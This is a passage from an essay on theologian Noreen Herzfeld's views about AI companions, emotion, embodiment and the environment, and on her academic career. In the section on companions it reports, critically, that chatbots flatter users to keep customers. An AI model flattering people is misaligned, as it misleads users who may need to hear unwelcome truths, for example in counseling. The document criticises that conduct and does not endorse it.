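Only the demand for gladness comes from theology. The argument's other premises are a claim about machines, that an AI has no body, and a claim about psychology, that emotion needs one. Herzfeld also has religious reasons to believe the psychological claim.

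*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that AI does have a body, made up of data centers, energy grids, training texts and chat interfaces. Herzfeld partly agrees, since she often reminds audiences that AI runs on huge banks of servers and not in a cloud. But a data center counts as a body in the sense Kagan needs only if the AI registers changes in it as a frightened person registers a racing heart. A robot that senses a failing battery and changes its plans comes closer to meeting that condition. Herzfeld must therefore mean a living body, and she has to show that only living bodies can produce emotion.

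Psychologists do not agree on what an emotion is. If Kagan is right, Herzfeld is too, at least about chatbots. A critic could say that fear is whatever makes a creature stop what it is doing and attend to a threat. By that definition, a machine might feel fear even though it has no pulse. Talking to a chatbot cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides would expect it to say the same things.

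The link between bodies and relationship raises a further difficulty for Christians, because the persons of the Trinity, Barth's model for relationship, related to one another before any of them had a body. Herzfeld told the Council on Foreign Relations that people look to AI because they have stopped believing in God, angels and the presence of the saints. Angels traditionally have no bodies either. She therefore can't mean that every relationship needs two bodies.

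Her best reply is in the last chapter, on the incarnation. She said in Madison that God took on flesh "in order to have a fully authentic relationship with us". On this view, anyone or anything needs a body to have a fully authentic relationship with a human. The position is consistent, but only Christians have reason to accept it, and it oddly implies that the Hebrew prophets, whom she likes to contrast with flattering chatbots, had a less than full relationship with God.

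A reader with no interest in Barth can still accept that gladness matters, because most people want friends who like them. But the four conditions are very demanding. Someone in a coma meets none of them, yet Herzfeld prefers the relational view partly because it leaves nobody out. She seems to need a low standard for having a relationship at all and a high one for having a full relationship. She came close to saying so at the webinar, where she spoke of "degrees of relationality". Flowers can comfort a hospital patient, she said, and a dog offers more because it responds. Allowing for degrees makes her conclusion more believable but also weaker. A chatbot may fall well short of a human friend and still offer more than flowers, and she hasn't said how much more.

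Toy raises a related objection from ecotheology, the study of God's relation to the natural world. Barth has been criticized for ranking humans far above the rest of creation, so it isn't surprising that a non-human AI does badly by his standards. Toy doesn't think this defeats the book, because Herzfeld set out to write about technology, not to settle disputes over Barth. That is generous, since her main conclusion depends on Barth's conditions. Her remarks about her dog are a better defense, because they show that something non-human can partly meet those conditions.

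### What companions do to other relationships

Herzfeld also argues against AI companions on grounds that do not depend on what machines feel. She quotes Sherry Turkle's description of love for a chatbot as "safe and made to measure" and replies that love is supposed to make people grow. On The UpWords Podcast, she recalled a boyfriend who took her to baseball games, which she expected to hate but found less boring once she knew something about them. In the Beatrice Institute interview, she said that life in a community should "wear the rough spots off of you", and that robots that are always cheerful would not do this. She blames much of chatbots' flattery on competition between companies, since customers can easily leave a chatbot that annoys them. She thinks flattery is especially dangerous in counseling, where people may need to hear something unwelcome.

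A company could sell a companion that argues back. Herzfeld could answer that the disagreement is still tailored to the customer who ordered it. Her point about freedom is more useful here than her point about emotion, because a human boyfriend can bring something into the relationship that his girlfriend did not ask for, such as an interest in baseball.

Her evidence on the book's second question, how AI changes relations between people, is thinner. She retells Turkle's story of a woman in a nursing home who was so taken with a robotic baby that she ignored her visiting grandchild, but that is one case. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a US and British survey in which nearly 80 percent of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience with chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10 percent of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no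 other age group had a higher rate. Most users do not seem to be falling in love, but they might still be spending time with chatbots that they would once have spent with friends. Those figures don't measure that.

Herzfeld proposes that congregations look after the people most likely to be alone, such as the elderly, the sick and single parents. She told the Council on Foreign Relations that people with close relationships will not find a computer an enticing substitute. This seems right, but it leaves open what to say to someone nobody visits, whose only alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all.

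### Tools and nothing more

At the end of the book, Herzfeld concludes that AIs are valuable when people use them well, but are "tools and nothing more". She approves of programs with one job, such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. Problems start when people make a tool act like a person. Her example in Madison was Father Justin, a virtual priest that Catholic Answers built to answer questions about Catholicism. People began confessing to it, though it could neither absolve them nor keep their confessions secret.

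Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, denies that AIs are conscious or suffer. Herzfeld's view is nearer to Suleyman's, and she has called the question of rights for AI "wishful thinking". But she also thinks that how people treat robots shapes their own character, so she could support Anthropic's ban on cruelty toward its models without sharing its uncertainty about their moral status.

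She closes the book, as she did *In Our Image*, with guidelines drawn from the *Rule of St. Benedict*. Technology should always serve love of neighbor. People should value it as a gift without making an idol of it, and should make it with reverence, as part of the creativity God gave them. She has since become stricter in conversation. When the host of The UpWords Podcast asked which AI program a beginner might safely try, she suggested that they "not use it at all", mainly because of the electricity it consumes.

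## University posts, affiliations and present role

Herzfeld wrote her books while teaching at CSB+SJU. Her doctorate had given her a second subject to teach, and after 2000 she taught undergraduates both computer science and theology. She later also taught at the School of Theology and Seminary. She chaired Computer Science twice and served on more than 25 committees over forty years, according to CSB+SJU.

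### Teaching two subjects

In the early 2000s Herzfeld developed a computer ethics course to fit the core curriculum, which undergraduates must complete whatever their major, so the course could reach students who would never learn to program. In March 2004 she gave a public talk on video games, listed in CSB+SJU's *Speaking Engagements*. She asked what players learn from the games about being human, and examined what she called a "disturbing relationship" between the games, Hollywood and the Pentagon.

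She still talks about programming as someone who has taught it. At her March 2026 lecture in Madison, recorded by Upper House, a listener asked about AI and coding. She replied that asking the chatbot Claude for a program is one more step in a long history. Programmers first wrote in zeros and ones, then in assembly language, which allowed some words, and then in languages further and further from the machine. She said that writing a program is only the first third of the job. Someone must also test and debug it, and then maintain it as the needs of a business change, and both are harder when Claude has written something long or obscure. Her three stages describe the work well, but they no longer separate what people do from what AI can do, because current systems also test and repair the programs they write.

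She has also watched automation change her own workplace. When she started teaching, every department had a secretary, and now a whole division might share one. She expects AI to displace more office jobs, and she doubts that a universal basic income would make up for the loss, because people need to feel useful. This is slightly at odds with *In Our Image*, where she warned against finding one's center in work. She could reply that being needed is a kind of relationship, which people lose along with the job.

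CSB+SJU list two of her recent theology courses, "Theology in the Light of Science" and an honors course called "Spiritual Traditions of Islam". From 2004 to 2007 she was director of the Koch Chair in Catholic Thought and Culture. The CSB+SJU catalog lists her two successors as holders of the chair rather than directors, so she may have run its activities without being the Koch professor herself. The post was unusual for a Quaker, which she still called herself in 2026.

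### The Reuter Professorship

Herzfeld's longest-held post after her doctorate was the Nicholas and Bernice Reuter Professorship of Science and Religion. Nicholas Reuter, a cancer doctor in St. Cloud, Minnesota, graduated from Saint John's in 1966, and his wife Bernice graduated from Saint Benedict in 1967. They endowed the professorship to encourage conversation between science and religion. Nicholas does not think the two are in conflict, because he believes each new discovery reveals more of the complexity of God's creation.

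The Reuters established the professorship in 2010, and the CSB+SJU catalog dates Herzfeld's term from 2011 to 2025. She was the first to hold it, so the one-year gap is probably the time between the gift and her formal appointment. The biography by ZRS Koper says she returned from her doctorate in 2000 "as Reuter Professor", which can't be right because the chair did not exist for another ten years. Whoever wrote the biography seems to have combined her return with her later title.

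As Reuter Professor, she organized annual lectures, visited classes and led conversations about books. CSB+SJU add that she won many grants focused on how to encourage teachers to bring science and religion together. CSB+SJU's online archive, *Reuter Professorship in Science and Religion*, has separate collections for the lectures, the books and the other publications. Herzfeld has said the chair allowed her to play a major part in a new field, the interaction of technology and religion, and to reach an audience outside Minnesota.

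Reuter's remark about discovery suits a chemist or an astronomer, who finds out how the world already works, better than it suits someone like Herzfeld, who studies machines that people have chosen to build. She also spoke on more conventional topics. In November 2017 she discussed the ethics of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, at a Saint John's event called Politics and a Pint.

Her talk "Outsourcing Memory", which she gave in Philadelphia in October 2016 and in Alexandria, Minnesota, the following April, was closer to her books. People now rely on Google, Facebook and Instagram to remember much for them. According to the summary in CSB+SJU's list, this treats memories as static, eternal and separable from the brain and body, whereas recent neuroscience describes them differently. The criticism seems overdone when applied to people who post holiday photographs, since few of them hold any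 theory of memory. It works better against the hope of surviving as a computer backup, which she had attacked in 2009. If a living brain keeps changing its memories, a perfect record of them at one moment leaves out part of remembering. A believer in uploading could answer that a copied mind might keep revising its memories too. Herzfeld would then need her larger argument, that a person needs a living body.

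### Islam, Sarajevo and Koper

Herzfeld works on Islam as well as AI, and her work on Islam has taken her abroad repeatedly. In 2008 she spent five months in Sarajevo as a Fulbright Scholar, on her sixth trip to Bosnia and Herzegovina. According to ZRS Koper, she taught at a Catholic school, the Franciscan Theological Seminary, and a Muslim one, the Institute of Islamic Sciences, as well as at the University of Sarajevo. That October she gave a talk at Saint John's called "Not What I Ordered", about the people she had met, the problems the country still faced, and being a woman teacher in secular, Muslim and Catholic settings.

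The war of 1992 to 1995 divided Bosnians largely into Muslim Bosniaks, Catholic Croats and Orthodox Serbs. Herzfeld has written on reconciliation between Muslims and Christians there, and ZRS Koper lists "Conflict and Identity in Bosnia" among her research areas. *Technology and Religion* had its origins in Sarajevo, which helps to explain why it covers more than one faith. Bosnia is in some ways a harder subject than chatbots for Herzfeld, who puts relationship at the center of being human, because people there had everything she finds missing in a machine, including bodies and feelings, and still went to war with their neighbors.

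In the fall of 2016, when the Islamic State group (ISIS) held territory in Iraq and Syria, Herzfeld gave a talk called "Is ISIS Islamic?" four times around Minnesota, twice in Catholic churches in the Minneapolis suburbs. She later gave it in Owatonna, Minnesota, and in Naples, Florida. She explained the basics of Islam and what the Qur'an says about war, women, slavery and dealings with non-Muslims, then invited her listeners to make up their own minds. This was respectful, but it asked a lot of people who may have known little about Islam. Reading those passages is not enough to settle the question, because Muslims themselves disagree about how to apply them.

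Herzfeld is a senior research fellow at the Institute for Philosophical and Religious Studies at ZRS Koper, on the Slovenian coast. In some of her American biographies, the title is translated as senior research associate. CSB+SJU say she has used the position to build connections between American scholars and colleagues abroad.

### The Vatican group and her edited books

Herzfeld is also a member of the AI Research Group of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department of the Catholic Church's central administration. The group works for the dicastery's Centre for Digital Culture. According to Upper House, she co-wrote and edited the group's book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, which Pickwick published in 2024.

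The book draws on Pope Francis's call for a "culture of encounter", in which people go out to meet others and pay attention to them. Herzfeld and her co-authors use that idea, with other parts of Catholic social thought, to assess AI's effects on human relationships and recommend better ways of using it. They also ask whether a machine could be conscious or count as a person, and what sort of relationship people could have with one. *The Artifice of Intelligence* addresses nearly the same questions, but draws on Barth, a Protestant, rather than on Catholic sources. The book is a work of scholarship, not a statement of Church teaching.

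Sources give different subtitles for the book. The correct one, *Ethical and Anthropological Investigations*, appears in the notice for a lecture by Herzfeld. ZRS Koper replaces the last word with "Issues", and Upper House replaces it with "Explorations".

In Madison she quoted Pope Leo's view that human dignity lies partly in the ability to "enter into authentic relationships with others", which is close to her own view, and borrowed his phrase "love for sale" to describe companion chatbots. From Pope Francis she took the criticism of what she called the technological paradigm, the belief that more technology will solve every problem. These shared views suggest why a Quaker could work comfortably on a Vatican project, though they don't show that she or the group influenced either pope. Her Quaker side showed when she discussed prayer. She said that people who only ask God for things are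 treating God like "a souped-up AI" when they should be listening.

She had edited two earlier collections. MDPI published *Religion and the New Technologies* in 2017, and Lexington brought out *Religious and Cultural Implications of Technology-Mediated Relationships in a Post-Pandemic World*, which she co-edited, in 2023. These and the Vatican group's book are the "three major volumes" that CSB+SJU credited her with editing when she retired. The same tribute credits her with four monographs, which is slightly high because it seems to include *The Limits of Perfection*, a set of conference proceedings.

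### Emerita, and still at work

CSB+SJU honored Herzfeld as professor emerita in 2025 and gave the Reuter Professorship to Father John Klassen. Klassen taught chemistry at the colleges before he became abbot of Saint John's Abbey, which he led for 23 years until January 2024. As a chemist and monk, he fits the donors' idea of a dialogue between science and religion more closely than Herzfeld did.

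Her current position is unclear. The catalog lists her among the emeriti in both computer science and theology and mentions no present post. But *Noreen Herzfeld, Ph.D*, an AI and Faith profile from June 2026 or earlier, calls her a professor at the School of Theology and Seminary and director of its Benedictine Spirituality and the Environment Program. Upper House listed nearly the same directorship in March, with "Ecotheology" in place of "the Environment".

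The School's pages do not confirm this. In November 2025, its faculty page listed her among neither the current nor the retired teachers. CSB+SJU's *SOT Non-Degree Studies and Other Programs*, part of the 2026 catalog, includes a fifteen-credit Certificate in Benedictine Spirituality but no program on the environment. These omissions are weak evidence, because the colleges are slow to update their pages. In November 2025, CSB+SJU still listed her as Reuter Professor on one page and as an ordinary professor on another, and ZRS Koper had not changed her title by August 2026.

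The best evidence is Herzfeld's passing remark, near the end of her Madison lecture, that she had been in a meeting that afternoon "with my seminary faculty", who were discussing a policy on AI. So she was still taking part in the School's affairs after retiring from her main post. She most likely also runs the program, which may be too small or informal to appear in a catalog of degrees and certificates.

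AI and Faith is a network that helps religious communities think about AI. Its executive director, Greg Cootsona, interviewed Herzfeld after the lecture. His reading group in Chico, California, had spent a year on *The Artifice of Intelligence*, and she had joined them by video. He recalled that when he first met her, three or four years earlier, she was already worried about how much water AI uses and complained that nobody was talking about it.

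The new program takes her back toward a subject she once nearly chose. During her two-year leave in Berkeley, she grew tired of "this computer stuff" and asked her professor of Celtic spirituality whether she could write her dissertation with him. He got her talking about AI, then told her that anyone who spoke so articulately about something knew what she was called to do. She said she left his office swearing, but she now thinks he was right.

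Her environmental work still involves AI, which she believes is on a "collision course" with the climate. She told the Madison audience that most large technology companies had promised to cut their fossil fuel use by 2030 but had dropped those promises in the race to build a machine as intelligent as a person. Her religious argument comes from the second creation story in Genesis, in which God makes people out of dirt and tells them to till the ground and keep it. Herzfeld thinks this story is there to humble readers, in case the first story, about the image of God, has made them proud.

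She is less convincing about what AI could do for the climate. She said people already know the solutions and lack only the political will, which AI cannot supply. She is right that AI can map every tree in a forest but can't stop anyone from cutting one down. But political will depends partly on price, and if AI helped engineers design a cheaper battery, governments would need less of it to replace fossil fuels. Whether such gains would outweigh the electricity AI consumes depends on the size of each, and she gave no figures for either.

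At the faculty meeting, one of her colleagues had refused to use AI at all. He objected to its environmental impact, its biases, its threat to privacy, and companies' use of scholars' writing without permission. Herzfeld called this "a highly principled moral stand" and said she wouldn't argue with it. But she thought AI had become almost unavoidable, since even a Google search now begins with an AI summary. She advised her audience to use it sparingly and not as a toy.
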